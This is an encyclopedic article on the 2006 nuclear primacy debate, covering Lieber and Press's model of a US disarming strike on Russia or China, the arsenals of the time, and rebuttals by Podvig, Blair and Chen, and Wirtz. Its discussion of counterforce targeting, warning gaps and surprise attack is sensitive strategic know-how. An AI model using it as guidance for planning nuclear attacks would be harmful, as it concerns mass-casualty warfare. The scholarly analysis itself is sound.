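# The nuclear primacy debate: could the United States disarm Russia or China in a first strike?

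## What a disarming nuclear strike is, and the arsenals of 2006

The nuclear primacy debate is about whether one nuclear power could destroy another's long-range nuclear weapons so completely, in a single attack, that the victim could not strike back. From the early 1960s, most specialists thought that neither Washington nor Moscow could do this to the other. But in 2006 two American political scientists, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, argued in the *Foreign Affairs* article *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* that the United States was on the verge of being able to disarm Russia or China. *The End of MAD?* (2006), their longer academic paper, describes the computer model behind the claim.

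Strategists use "first strike", or "disarming strike", to mean an attack intended to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. A government that fires a nuclear weapon at an invading army has used nuclear weapons first, but it has not attempted a first strike. Attacking nuclear forces rather than cities is called counterforce, and the US Air Force favoured it early. In a February 1954 speech quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Nathan Twining, then the service's chief of staff, contrasted victory by "the depopulation of a nation" with victory by "the disarming of a nation" and said that the United States could now aim to disarm.

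A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. When each of two rivals could destroy the other's society even after being struck first, the condition is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Nuclear primacy is the ability to escape MAD by destroying all of an adversary's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike.

A disarming strike must destroy all of the enemy's warheads, because even an attack that destroys 95 percent of a force of 1,000 leaves 50, enough for one on each of 50 cities if they all work. Planners use the term "damage limitation" for the more modest aim of reducing the harm from retaliation without necessarily eliminating it.

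### How nuclear weapons survive an attack

Long-range nuclear weapons sit in silos, on mobile launchers, in submarines and on bombers, and each of these protects them in a different way.

A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that holds one intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Its concrete and steel protect the missile, but satellites can photograph the site, and an attacker can work out its coordinates years in advance. Because blast weakens quickly with distance, a warhead has to explode very close to a hardened silo to destroy the missile inside, so accuracy matters more than explosive power. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half the warheads are expected to land.

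Mobile launchers rely on movement for protection. A nuclear explosion some distance away can overturn a heavy truck carrying a missile, but the attacker has to know where the truck will be when the warhead arrives. An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and in that time the truck may travel many kilometres from its last known position. A truck parked in its garrison does not have this protection.

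A ballistic missile submarine, which carries long-range nuclear missiles and can stay submerged for months, relies on concealment for protection. An attacker must find it in a very large volume of water and track it until the moment of attack. In port it is vulnerable because it is large, unarmoured and tied to a known pier.

Bombers can survive a first strike only if they take off before the warheads land, because their airfields are few and easy to destroy. Their crews must therefore stay close to the aircraft, with the weapons already loaded. Missiles fired from a submarine near the coast can cut the time available for takeoff to ten minutes or less. Bombers that do get away still have to fly through the enemy's air defences.

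The United States spreads its nuclear forces across silos, submarines and bombers, an arrangement called the triad, so that an attacker has to solve several different problems at once. Timing is one difficulty, because if the first warheads hit the submarine bases, the explosions warn the bomber and missile crews.

Most of these protections work only when a country puts them into effect. Patrols wear out engines and hulls and tire crews, so in ordinary times a country keeps only part of its force at sea or on the road. Its alert level, the number of weapons it has dispersed and ready to fire, is low in peacetime and higher in a crisis. An arsenal that is safe during a crisis may therefore be vulnerable in peacetime. Lieber and Press's argument depends on this difference. They concede in their academic paper that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal would still probably fail, but say a surprise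 attack at peacetime alert levels would have a reasonable chance of success. The political scientist Jeffrey Lantis quotes this passage with some alarm in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (2007).

A government that doubts its silos would survive an attack can also choose launch on warning. It fires its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the warheads arrive, so that they hit empty silos. This requires radars or satellites that can detect the attack and leaders willing to decide within minutes, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

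An attacker may try decapitation, an attack on the leaders who would order retaliation and on the communications that would carry the order. The missiles might survive but never be fired because no order reaches them. A country can guard against this by letting lower-ranking commanders launch on their own authority, but Lieber and Press acknowledge that this makes an unauthorised launch more likely.

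### American superiority in the 1950s, and its end

For some years the United States had something close to primacy. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 but, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control*, had no aircraft able to deliver one to North America until 1954. Soviet bombers used a limited number of airfields, and Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, made Soviet atomic capability its first target. Lieber and Press write that if the Red Army had invaded Western Europe, Washington meant to respond at once with an enormous nuclear attack, aimed at China and the Soviet satellite states as well as the Soviet Union, and to win the war that way. The highest level of the US government had approved those plans.

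It is less certain how well such a strike would have worked. The best evidence comes from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret body that gave the president yearly estimates of what a nuclear war would do to both sides. William Burr published the surviving summaries for the National Security Archive in *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear War* (2014). In 1957 the subcommittee studied a hypothetical war in 1960 that began with a Soviet surprise attack. In this scenario, American retaliation left the Soviet Union with "no remaining capability to deliver a nuclear attack" on the United States, but between 46 and 85 million Americans died, depending on how ready the air defences were. The next year the subcommittee estimated 50 million American deaths and still concluded that the "balance of strength" would lie with the United States.

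These early studies assumed that Moscow would strike first, so they do not measure what an American first strike could have achieved. They do show that officials of the period thought a country could come out ahead in a nuclear war even if it suffered heavy damage.

In a special study of October 1959, the subcommittee's staff warned that once the Soviet Union had long-range missiles, on land or at sea, the assumption that the United States would prevail would become "questionable". American forces would then have to destroy the missiles at their source, and would need as much warning as possible. The Soviet Union had first tested an ICBM two years earlier. Documents in the National Security Archive's *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (2001) show that Kennedy and his aides still briefly considered a limited first strike on Soviet military targets during the Berlin crisis of 1961.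 The 1962 study, which unlike its predecessors included a war that the United States began, again found that the balance favoured the United States.

A year later the finding changed. General Leon Johnson, the subcommittee's director, briefed Kennedy and the National Security Council on 12 September 1963 about several imagined wars set between 1964 and 1968. Neither country could come through a full exchange in any of them "without suffering very severe damage and high casualties", even if the United States launched first. Kennedy concluded that the two countries had reached a "nuclear stalemate" and that pre-emption no longer offered an advantage. The United States still had many more weapons than the Soviet Union, but it could no longer stop enough of the Soviet ones from arriving.

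Neither government accepted the stalemate as permanent. American war plans kept an option to strike first on warning of a Soviet attack. Over the following decades the United States made its missiles more accurate and put several warheads on each, aimed weapons at Soviet command posts, invested in missile defence and sent attack submarines to follow Soviet missile submarines. The Soviet Union built an enormous arsenal, hoping to gain superiority. Lieber and Press think both sides had sensible reasons to try to break the stalemate, but that neither came close to doing so.

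The size of the forces accounts for much of the failure. By 1990 the Soviet Union had almost 1,300 ICBMs, and its missile submarines were making about 60 patrols a year. An attack that destroyed 99 percent of those ICBMs would have left 13, some able to carry ten warheads each, not counting the submarines at sea. Launch on warning made the attacker's position worse. By the 1970s American satellites could give about 25 minutes' notice of a missile attack, so a Soviet planner had to consider that the American silos might be empty by the time his warheads reached them.

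### The forces of 2006

Lieber and Press reopened the question because nuclear arsenals had shrunk and Russian readiness had fallen even further. *World nuclear forces, 2006* (Kile, Fedchenko and Kristensen 2006), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the fullest public count for the start of 2006. The numbers below come from that chapter except where marked. Details about Russian and Chinese readiness come mostly from Lieber and Press, who were arguing one side of the debate.

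| Country | Force | Number | Warheads | Usual readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | ICBMs in silos | 500 | 1,050 | On alert, ready to launch within minutes |
| United States | Submarine missiles | 336, for 14 submarines | 2,016 | About 40 patrols a year; two submarines in conversion |
| United States | Long-range bombers | 106 | 1,955 | 72 assigned to wartime missions; off round-the-clock alert since 1991 |
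| Russia | ICBMs in silos | 242 | 1,538 | On combat duty, but over 80 percent past their original service lives |
| Russia | ICBMs on mobile launchers | 270 | 270 | Usually in garrison; patrols rare |
| Russia | Submarine missiles | 192, for 12 submarines | 672 | About two patrols a year; two submarines in overhaul |
| Russia | Long-range bombers | 78 | 872 | At two bases, with warheads stored elsewhere |
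| China | ICBMs in silos | 20 (18 in Lieber and Press) | One per missile | Unfuelled, with warheads stored apart |
| China | Long-range submarine missiles | None | None | One submarine with short-range missiles, which had never made a deterrent patrol |
| China | Long-range bombers | None | None | About 20 medium-range bombers |

The totals are 5,021 long-range warheads for the United States and 3,352 for Russia. The other standard source of the time, the Nuclear Notebook, a column of estimates in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, has similar figures. *Nuclear Weapons Reassert Russian Might, Sort Of*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the Notebook's count for Russia as about 3,500 operational strategic warheads, the fewest since the mid-1970s. For China, the Federation reports up to 130 deployed warheads out of a stockpile of some 200, and Kile and colleagues also put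 the deployed force at about 130. Hans Kristensen was an author of both series, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

Lieber and Press count nine Russian missile submarines, usually all in port at once, while Kile and colleagues count twelve, or ten without the two in overhaul. The patrol rate matters more to an attacker than the total, because submarines at the same few piers can be destroyed together. Patrols fell from about 60 in 1990 to about two a year after 2000.

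The table also leaves out shorter-range weapons. Russia had about 2,330 of these warheads, including those for air defence and for use at sea. The usual definition of primacy excludes them because they could not reach the United States, but some could have reached its allies.

China's force was far smaller. Most of its 130 or so warheads were for missiles and aircraft that could not reach the American mainland. Only the DF-5A, a large liquid-fuelled missile in a fixed silo, could. Lieber and Press put the number of DF-5As at 18, based on unclassified US government assessments, and most of the debate has repeated that figure. The Pentagon's 2006 table, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, lists 20, a difference that would hardly change an attacker's task. Both arsenals have changed since then. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) now counts 327 Russian ICBMs, and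 China has built the new silo fields that Kristensen (2026) describes.

In 2006 the Chinese missiles were kept unfuelled, with their warheads in storage. Fuelling one took an estimated two hours, so China could not launch on warning of an attack. It also could not keep the force ready for long, because according to Lieber and Press the fuel began to corrode the missile after 24 hours.

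## The case that the United States could disarm Russia or China

Lieber and Press built their computer model around Russia because it was the hardest case. Russia had the largest arsenal after the American one, so if a surprise attack could destroy it, no other country's force was likely to be safe. They concluded that a surprise attack on Russia would have a good chance of success, and that the United States already had a first-strike capability against China.

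### Three trends

American weapons had become more capable since the Cold War, even as their number fell. Lieber and Press list upgrades to every part of the triad. The navy had replaced its older submarine missiles with the substantially more accurate Trident II D-5, and had put a new, more powerful warhead on many of the D-5s. It had also moved more of its missile submarines to the Pacific, where they could patrol near the Chinese coast or fire at Russia from a direction that Russian radar covered badly.

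The air force had armed its B-52 bombers with nuclear cruise missiles that Russian and Chinese air-defence radars probably could not detect. It had given the B-2 stealth bomber the electronics to fly at extremely low altitude. In 2005 it finished dismantling the MX, its most lethal land-based missile, to comply with arms control agreements. But it was moving the MX's high-yield warheads to the older Minuteman missile, and had upgraded the Minuteman's guidance to match the MX's accuracy.

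Most of this change came from better parts for weapons the United States already had, so a count of missiles and bombers would not have shown it. The upgrades were still under way. The W-76, the warhead on most American submarine missiles, could explode only well above the ground. The navy was fitting it with a new fuse that would also let it explode at or near ground level, which works much better against a silo. Lieber and Press expected the programme to give about a thousand warheads this ability.

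Russia's forces had meanwhile declined by more than the official cuts suggested. Compared with the Soviet Union in its last days, Russia had 39 percent fewer long-range bombers, 58 percent fewer ICBMs and 80 percent fewer missile submarines. Lieber and Press thought much of what remained was in poor condition. Submarine crews rarely went to sea and were losing the skills they needed to evade American forces. In 2004 President Vladimir Putin attended a test of several submarine missiles, which all failed to launch or veered off course, and similar failures followed the next year. New submarines were far behind schedule. Moscow planned to cut its ICBMs by another 35 percent by 2010, and outside experts expected as few as 150 ICBMs to remain at the end of the decade.

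The argument depended even more on weaknesses in Russia's early warning system. According to Lieber and Press, Soviet and Russian satellites had never been able to reliably detect missiles launched from American submarines, so Russian commanders depended on ground-based radar. The radar network had a large gap facing the Pacific. If American submarines fired missiles through it, Russian leaders probably would not know about the attack until the warheads exploded. Coverage of the North Atlantic was also patchy, and in places would give only a few minutes' warning.

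Moscow could have responded by keeping more submarines at sea and more mobile missiles on the road. Lieber and Press accepted that this would help, but only for a time. The mobile missiles were ageing, their replacements were late, and the United States was getting better at tracking both submarines and mobile launchers.

China's modernization was too slow to make its nuclear force much less vulnerable. Since the mid-1980s China had been trying to develop a mobile ICBM, the DF-31, and a new missile for a future submarine. American intelligence agencies had been predicting for decades that the DF-31 would arrive soon. China had put most of its effort into conventional forces, and Lieber and Press saw little chance that it would have a survivable nuclear force within ten years.

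### How the model worked

To estimate the combined effect of these trends, Lieber and Press simulated an American attack on Russia, using unclassified formulas that defence analysts had relied on for decades. Their longer paper, *The End of MAD?*, gives the full account and describes the simulation as a simple nuclear exchange model.

They assigned 2,890 American nuclear weapons to a list of 799 targets, an average of between three and four weapons per target. Both numbers come from the political scientist James Wirtz, who cites them in one of the letters that Lantis and colleagues published in reply to the paper. Wirtz also points out that the list left out Russian command posts, so the simulated attack had to succeed by destroying Russia's nuclear weapons rather than by decapitation.

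Next they assigned the most accurate weapons to the hardest targets, especially the silos, and the fastest-arriving weapons to the Russian forces that could react most quickly. These included mobile missiles, which their crews could fire from inside their garrisons if they had enough warning.

Lieber and Press also wanted the first strikes to come from weapons that Russia would struggle to detect, so their plan aimed at least one submarine warhead or stealthy cruise missile at every Russian weapon system. A submarine in the Pacific could exploit the gap in Russia's radar network. A cruise missile flies far more slowly than a ballistic missile, so it would have to avoid detection.

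Lieber and Press modeled Russia at its peacetime alert level, with its submarines in port, its bombers at a few airfields and its mobile missiles in garrison. They assumed that American forces were at full readiness and that Russia had not noticed the preparations. When specialists writing online questioned the assumption about mobile missiles, Lieber and Press agreed that there was little firm evidence about how often the missiles patrolled. They had relied on interviews with a few experts, who believed that at times none were on patrol.

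Lieber and Press assumed that Russia would launch nothing before the first American warheads landed, and they justified this with their account of the Russian warning system. They then used formulas to estimate each target's chance of surviving, based on its hardness and the accuracy, explosive power and reliability of the weapons attacking it.

In the simulation, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and ICBM. Lieber and Press used standard estimates of how often missiles fail and how far warheads miss, then made the estimates worse to see whether the result would change. The attack still destroyed all of Russia's long-range force when American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than expected, when only 70 percent of them worked, or when Russian silos were 50 percent harder than expected. In *Foreign Affairs* they report these tests separately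 and give no result for all three problems at once.

The test with 70 percent reliability is more demanding than it looks. Suppose that a weapon always destroys its target when it works, and that failures are independent. If the attacker spreads 2,890 weapons evenly over 799 targets, each target gets three or four. A target with three weapons aimed at it has a 2.7 percent chance of surviving, and a target with four has a 0.8 percent chance, so about 12 of the 799 targets would survive.

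The attacker needs some further advantage to get from 12 survivors to none. One warhead might destroy several targets close together, such as launchers parked in the same garrison, or commanders might fire spare missiles to replace those that fail at launch. This rough calculation shows that the published result depends on more than having three or four weapons for each target, but it does not refute that result.

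Lieber and Press had reasons to think their model understated American power. Their attack plan was simple, while the US government had spent decades perfecting its own. A real attack might begin by striking Russian command posts or sabotaging radar stations. The public figures for the accuracy and reliability of American weapons might also be too low. Ten years later, in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) reported that they had repeated their calculations with the Defense Department's own method of estimating damage and confirmed the core results. They invited readers to contact them for the details, which the essay did not include.

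Wirtz objected mainly to the model's assumptions. He argued that assuming Russia is in its weakest posture and does not launch before impact amounts to assuming a successful American first strike before the analysis begins. He is right that the model cannot show how likely Russia would be to fire in time. It tests only whether American weapons were numerous and accurate enough to destroy the whole force if Russia did not fire. From the mid-1960s until the end of the Cold War, the United States could not have destroyed the whole Soviet force even if Moscow had not fired.

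Wirtz also argued that an attack of this size would use up almost the entire American arsenal and leave the United States weaker than Britain, France or China. In their response to Lantis and colleagues, Lieber and Press replied that the United States would still have more than 350 deployed long-range warheads available immediately and more than 1,000 operational within days, so it would remain the strongest nuclear power by a wide margin.

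Lieber and Press also argued that missile defence might protect the United States from retaliation if its first strike missed a few missiles. They agreed with critics that Russia or China could easily overwhelm American defences with a full salvo of warheads and decoys. But a country that had just suffered a first strike would have very few missiles left, if any, and even a modest defence might stop those.

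### Why an alert would not have saved China's missiles

Lieber and Press's argument that the United States could disarm Russia depended on surprise, but they wrote that an American first strike on China could succeed even during a crisis, with Chinese forces already on alert.

China's long-range missiles sat in fixed silos, so fuelling them and attaching their warheads would not make them harder to find. Even once they were fuelled, China could not launch them on warning because it had no advanced early warning system. Lieber and Press thought China would get no warning of missiles from American submarines or of an attack by hundreds of stealthy cruise missiles.

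China's small number of targets also made a disarming strike easier. Lieber and Press report no separate simulation for China in *Foreign Affairs*, and they hardly needed one, because ten warheads for each of 18 silos comes to 180, less than a tenth of the 2,016 that the United States had for its submarines.

Many sources claimed that China was building decoy silos to make an attack harder. Lieber and Press calculated that China would need close to a thousand decoys to make its force as hard to target as Russia's, and they had seen no evidence of that many. Even with that many, Chinese commanders could never be sure that American sensors would not pick out the real silos.

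They did not expect the DF-31 to solve the problem either, because its range of about 8,000 kilometres meant it could reach the mainland United States only from China's far northeast, mainly Heilongjiang Province. Much of the province is mountainous, so the launchers might have to keep to a few hundred kilometres of good road or to one small plain, which would give an attacker a much smaller area to search.

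Lieber and Press took a longer-range version, the DF-31A, more seriously. They mentioned it only in passing in *Foreign Affairs*. But in their reply to Lantis and colleagues a few months later, they described the missile, which had a range of 12,000 kilometres, as the first relatively survivable Chinese missile that could effectively target the United States. They wrote that China would be vulnerable "alerted or not" until it had a robust force of them. The case that the United States could disarm China therefore depended on how long Beijing took to deploy a weapon it was already developing. Lieber and Press thought the American advantage would last for a decade or more.

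### What they did not claim

Lieber and Press wrote that a first strike "would entail many uncertainties" and that its success was not guaranteed. They also did not think a strike was likely. But they concluded that Russian leaders, who had known for decades that enough of their weapons would survive any attack, could no longer count on that.

Lieber and Press argued that whether primacy was good for the United States depended on its foreign policy as a whole. The benefits might exceed the risks if the country meant to remain globally pre-eminent, but the risks would outweigh them under a more restrained policy. In *Foreign Affairs* they describe how three groups might see primacy. Hawks would welcome it because they trusted American power and expected China to act more cautiously over Taiwan. Doves would fear that it might tempt Washington into more aggressive behaviour. Owls, who worry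 mostly about accidents and miscalculation, would expect Russia and China to build more weapons and keep them on higher alert, raising the risk of war by mistake.

In an online exchange with readers of the article that spring, Press said he favoured the more restrained foreign policy, and so thought the drawbacks and dangers of primacy probably outweighed its benefits. He hoped the article would make Americans debate whether to keep improving these weapons.

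In the same exchange, Press wrote that the improvements were probably aimed at China, not Russia, a point he thought readers had missed. He and Lieber could not imagine a near-term crisis between the United States and Russia serious enough for nuclear threats, but they found a war over Taiwan easier to imagine. If China began fueling its missiles during such a war, American commanders might think it was about to fire them and be tempted to strike first. Chinese leaders might also see American conventional attacks on their radars and command posts as the start of a disarming strike. Press expected China to respond to its vulnerability much more vigorously than Russia would.

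### From nuclear primacy to a theory of nuclear weapons

By 2009 Lieber and Press had turned from the great powers to smaller nuclear states such as North Korea. In *The Nukes We Need*, published in *Foreign Affairs* at the end of that year, they argued that deterrence might be far harder for the United States in the twenty-first century than before. They were worried about a conventional war that the United States was winning.

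In their 2016 essay, Lieber and Press explain why a weaker country might use nuclear weapons in such a war. In peacetime, almost anything is better for its leaders than a nuclear war with a superpower. But once American aircraft are bombing their command posts, doing nothing may be more dangerous. Leaders who lose wars to the United States often end up in prison or dead, as Manuel Noriega, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi did. The weaker country's leaders might therefore threaten to use a nuclear weapon, or use one, to force the United States to stop. Lieber and Press call this coercive escalation. NATO planned to do the same from the mid-1960s onwards, when it believed it would lose a conventional war against the Warsaw Pact.

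An American president facing such a threat would need a better option than destroying the enemy's cities. Lieber and Press proposed accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons, which could destroy the enemy's remaining nuclear forces while killing far fewer people. A low-yield weapon that explodes in the air creates little fallout, but it has to be very accurate to destroy a hardened target. Lodal's *The Counterforce Fantasy* quotes their judgement that a counterforce attack may be the "least bad option" after a limited nuclear strike.

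Some critics replied that accurate conventional bombs could destroy the same targets. Lieber and Press responded by comparing the most powerful American conventional bomb of the time, the GBU-57, with the smallest American nuclear weapon. The GBU-57 explodes with the force of three to five tons of TNT. The nuclear weapon has the force of about 300 tons, which gives it roughly four and a half times the destructive radius. A conventional bomb has to hit a hardened target directly, whereas a nuclear weapon can miss by a little and still destroy it. That margin matters when bad weather or jamming reduces accuracy and the attacker must destroy every weapon.

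Other critics doubted that the weapons would have suitable targets. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2010) conceded that there might be a case for low-yield, accurate weapons against an enemy with a small force based only in silos, but warned that an enemy that feared for its silos might fire more of its weapons at the outset. It also argued that no such enemy existed, because China, Iran and North Korea were all concentrating on mobile missiles. This was a real weakness in the case for the weapons, since accuracy is of little use against a launcher the attacker cannot locate. Lieber and Press (2017) later argued that advances in remote sensing were making hidden and mobile forces easier to find.

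The 2016 essay also changed the central claim. Lieber and Press now preferred the term "strategic primacy", meaning the ability to defeat an enemy's nuclear forces and other weapons of mass destruction by any available means. Besides American nuclear weapons, these means included missile defence, anti-submarine warfare, surveillance, cyberattack and conventional precision strikes. Lieber and Press believed that Washington was deliberately seeking this ability.

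The essay is also less focused on the United States. Lieber and Press describe the 2006 model as an illustration of what accuracy could do, and insist that their main message was never about the balance between the United States and Russia. The technology for accurate missiles was widely available, and Russia, China and Pakistan could acquire it. They also concede that many countries could make their nuclear forces much harder to destroy, given enough time and motivation.

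Their advice to Washington had also become firmer. In 2006 they had described the choice without making a recommendation, though Press had leaned against primacy. Now they wrote that, with wars against nuclear-armed states a real possibility, it would be "reckless" for the United States to go without modern counterforce weapons, both nuclear and conventional. They still warned against building so many that Russia and China joined an arms race. They did not say how many would be too many, and that would be hard to determine, since the same accurate warheads and sensors that threaten North Korea also threaten China.

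In 2020 they made the argument in a book, *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*. The theory of the nuclear revolution holds that nuclear weapons transformed international politics by making it impossible for one nuclear-armed state to defeat another. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review essay on the theory's recent critics, explains that if the theory is right, states should feel more secure and compete less, arms races should become pointless, and allies and strategic territory should matter less. The critics start from the fact that nuclear-armed states have kept competing.

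Lieber and Press had not planned to write a book about the theory of the nuclear revolution. In the acknowledgments they recall a day-long workshop at the University of Chicago where colleagues who had come to criticize the manuscript slowly persuaded them that it was a critique of that theory. One chapter, "Escaping Stalemate", is a version of their 2017 article. The 2006 claim became part of a broader explanation of why states keep competing. If a stalemate can end, a government has good reason to spend money on ending it or on stopping a rival from doing so.

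In their book, Lieber and Press do not deny that a nuclear war would be catastrophic, and they accept that nuclear weapons have helped to keep the peace among the great powers. They dispute the political conclusions that other scholars draw from the destructiveness of such a war. A scholarly review, also titled *The myth of the nuclear revolution* (2021), treats the destructiveness of a general war with thermonuclear weapons as one meaning of "nuclear revolution".

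In *The Return of Nuclear Escalation*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in late 2023, Lieber and Press argue that many countries now rely on nuclear weapons to make up for weak conventional forces, as NATO once did. They cite Russia's nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine, among other cases. An Atlantic Council report that draws on their work recommends different threats for different enemies. It rejects both a small force meant only for retaliation against cities and a policy based on counterforce alone. It concludes that the best deterrent against regional adversaries is probably the threat of a disarming strike after they use a nuclear weapon.

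## The case that Russia could still retaliate

The specialists who answered Lieber and Press in 2006 doubted that an American president could ever be confident of destroying all of Russia's nuclear forces, though few of them thought those forces were in good condition. Pavel Podvig, a Russian analyst then at Stanford University, made this argument in a letter to *Foreign Affairs*. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command systems, and Chen Yali, editor of the *Washington Observer*, wrote a longer critique. Alexei Arbatov, a former deputy chairman of the defence committee in Russia's parliament, accepted that the arsenal had declined and wanted Moscow to build new missiles faster.

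### Russia's condition

In *Open to question*, Podvig (2006) agreed that Russia had far fewer bombers, ICBMs and missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days. But the same comparison makes the United States look just as weak, because it had 66 percent fewer bombers than during the Cold War, half as many ICBMs and less than half as many missile submarines. Both countries had cut arsenals that were larger than they still needed, so the lower totals could not show that Russia's remaining weapons were decaying.

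Lieber and Press replied online that the smaller American arsenal was in many ways deadlier than the old one, and that a smaller Russian force gave it fewer targets. The number of targets is what matters for a first strike, and each silo Russia dismantles to comply with a treaty removes one, even if the missile inside worked perfectly.

The age of Russia's missiles is weaker evidence that Russia could be disarmed. Over 80 percent of its silo-based missiles had outlived their original service lives, but designers had initially set those lives at only seven to ten years for most of the missiles, and extended them as they learned how well the missiles kept. Russia regularly test-fired ICBMs that had spent 25 years or more in their silos, and Podvig reports that the tests succeeded. Reliability also matters less in retaliation, because only some of the surviving weapons need to work, whereas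 an attacker trying to destroy an entire force needs nearly all of its weapons to work.

Podvig also thought that Lieber and Press had picked out the failed missile tests and ignored many more successful ones. The submarine missiles that failed in front of Putin in 2004 were an older version that the navy was already replacing. One of the 2005 failures involved a missile converted to carry payloads into space, and in the other the capsule failed, not the missile. The Topol-M, Russia's newest ICBM, had failed in only one of 15 flight tests, although Lieber and Press had written that failed tests were holding up the new missiles.

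He was less accurate about the Bulava, a new submarine missile whose development he called "quite successful so far". It failed three consecutive tests between September and December 2006. The first submarine of the class built to carry it did not join the fleet until January 2013, a long delay of the kind Lieber and Press had expected.

Russian specialists worried more about production than about tests. In Sieff's *Russian Rocket Woes Undermining Confidence In Nuclear Arsenal* (2006), the analyst Pavel Baev puts Topol-M output at six to eight missiles a year, about a quarter of what Russia needed to replace its old Soviet ICBMs. Podvig suggested the rate was low because Russia had decided to concentrate on the mobile version, which it was about to deploy.

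At a press conference in April 2006, Arbatov repeated the American authors' figures for the Russian decline and urged the government to raise production from eight Topol-Ms a year to about 30, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *In Moscow, buzz over arms race II*. Over ten years, that would produce about 300 new missiles instead of 80. He and Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general of the missile forces, had made a similar argument before the *Foreign Affairs* article appeared. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Arbatov on Revising Nuclear Deterrence* (2005), they wanted Russia to keep modernizing so that it could stay at the ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads in its latest treaty with the United States.

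Dvorkin thought Lieber and Press had exaggerated Russia's inability to deter an attack but were closer to the truth in describing a general decline, according to *U.S. Nuclear Primacy Article Hits a Nerve* (2006), a leaked cable from the American embassy in Moscow.

Russia's ICBM force shrank less than outside experts had thought possible. It still has more than 300 missiles in 2026, compared with the 150 they thought it might have by 2010.

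Blair and Chen (2006), in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, objected instead that the collapse dated from 1991, when the Soviet Union broke apart and Russia drastically cut its patrols. By the mid-1990s the navy was struggling to keep a single missile submarine at sea, usually alternating between the Atlantic and the Pacific. The army's missile troops were struggling to keep one or two regiments of mobile missiles out of garrison. If the United States could find and destroy those few weapons in 2006, Blair and Chen argued, it could have done so ten years earlier, when it also had more warheads. This counts against the claim that primacy had only just arrived, but it does nothing to reassure Russia, because it implies that the weakness had lasted longer than Lieber and Press said.

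### Whether the United States could prepare in secret

The simulated attack assumed that American forces were fully prepared and that Russia had noticed nothing. Blair and Chen thought this was the least believable part of the model. In peacetime, the United States stored its bombers' nuclear weapons at their home bases, not on the aircraft. Arming and readying the first bombers would take at least 12 hours. Blair and Chen estimated that most of the force would take about 72 hours, although the stages they describe add up to 60.

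At the same time, the air force would need to assemble aircrews, open extra communications links and move refuelling tankers into place. Most refuelling would happen over Canada or the oceans. The navy would need to move submarines to their firing positions. Blair and Chen describe the arming of the bombers as "noisy" and easy to detect. If Washington armed them during a crisis, Russian intelligence would already be looking for signs of an attack.

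An attack without bombers would be easier to hide but weaker. The 2006 totals list 3,066 warheads for American land-based and submarine missiles, including about 288 for two submarines still in conversion. That leaves about 2,778, slightly fewer than the 2,890 weapons that Lieber and Press used, and firing them all would require every other submarine to be at sea and within range. The attack would also lack the bombers' stealthy cruise missiles, which were supposed to evade Russian radar.

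Visible preparations make surprise less likely, but Russia might see them and still not react. Wirtz, who otherwise sided with the critics, conceded in the letters that Lantis and colleagues published that surprise attacks sometimes happen and generally succeed. Governments often ignore signs that look obvious afterwards. He noted that Israeli intelligence had accurate and detailed indications that the Yom Kippur War of 1973 was coming and did very little about them.

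Wirtz thought politics was the greater obstacle. In calm times Russia leaves its submarines in port and its mobile missiles in garrison, so the United States has an opportunity to strike, but it has no motive that would justify the risk. A serious crisis might provide a motive, but Russia would then remove the opportunity by sending some submarines to sea and moving some launchers out of garrison. Because a government can take these modest steps without provoking anyone, Moscow would be more likely to take at least one of them after a warning.

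Blair and Chen add that Moscow had always planned to send most of its submarines to sea only in a crisis. Even during the Cold War, the Soviet navy normally kept just 15 to 25 percent of them at sea. The low patrol rate of 2006 was partly due to poor equipment and training, but it mainly reflected a judgement that a surprise attack outside a crisis was completely implausible.

Lieber and Press agreed online that such an attack was implausible and that Russia could make its forces less vulnerable by alerting them. In their reply to Lantis and colleagues, however, they doubted that Russian leaders would be content to rely on alerting them in time. They wrote that great powers do not usually leave their forces open to surprise attack, and that Russia, which Germany had surprised in June 1941, was even less likely to do so. They also repeated that dispersal would protect Russia only temporarily.

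The reply explains why Moscow might want to fix its weakness but does not show how Washington could exploit it. The example of 1941 also supports Wirtz's point about ignored signs, since Stalin had received many warnings of the German invasion.

The one exception to Wirtz's dilemma is the first hours or days of a crisis, when the United States already has a motive to strike and Russia has not yet dispersed its weapons. Blair and Chen acknowledge that if Russia seemed about to move its mobile missiles, American leaders might feel more pressure to strike before the chance was gone. But they fault Lieber and Press for treating every alert as destabilizing. Once the missiles were safely out of their garrisons, Russia would have a force that could survive, and both sides would have less reason to shoot first. The United States would also have trouble striking before the missiles dispersed, because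 arming its bombers takes at least most of a day.

### How many weapons are away from base

The dilemma depends on Russia's whole force being exposed in peacetime, which the critics also disputed. In one version of the model that Blair and Chen describe, all 291 of Russia's SS-25 mobile missiles were in their 40 garrisons. In the other, about nine were in the field but visible to American satellites.

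Experts with access to intelligence told Blair and Chen that at least one regiment was typically in the field, often two and occasionally three. Each regiment has nine missiles, so one to three regiments would have 9 to 27. Podvig thought it was plausible that patrols were infrequent, but called it "a stretch" to assume that there were none.

Lieber and Press had also relied on unnamed experts, and nobody without classified information can tell which account is right. But Lieber and Press's argument required only that every launcher be in garrison on some days. Blair and Chen answered that Washington was unlikely to be waiting for such a day to start a nuclear war. Lieber and Press also pointed out that Podvig, in a draft paper, had modelled an American attack in which most of the mobile missiles were in garrison and the few outside had already been located.

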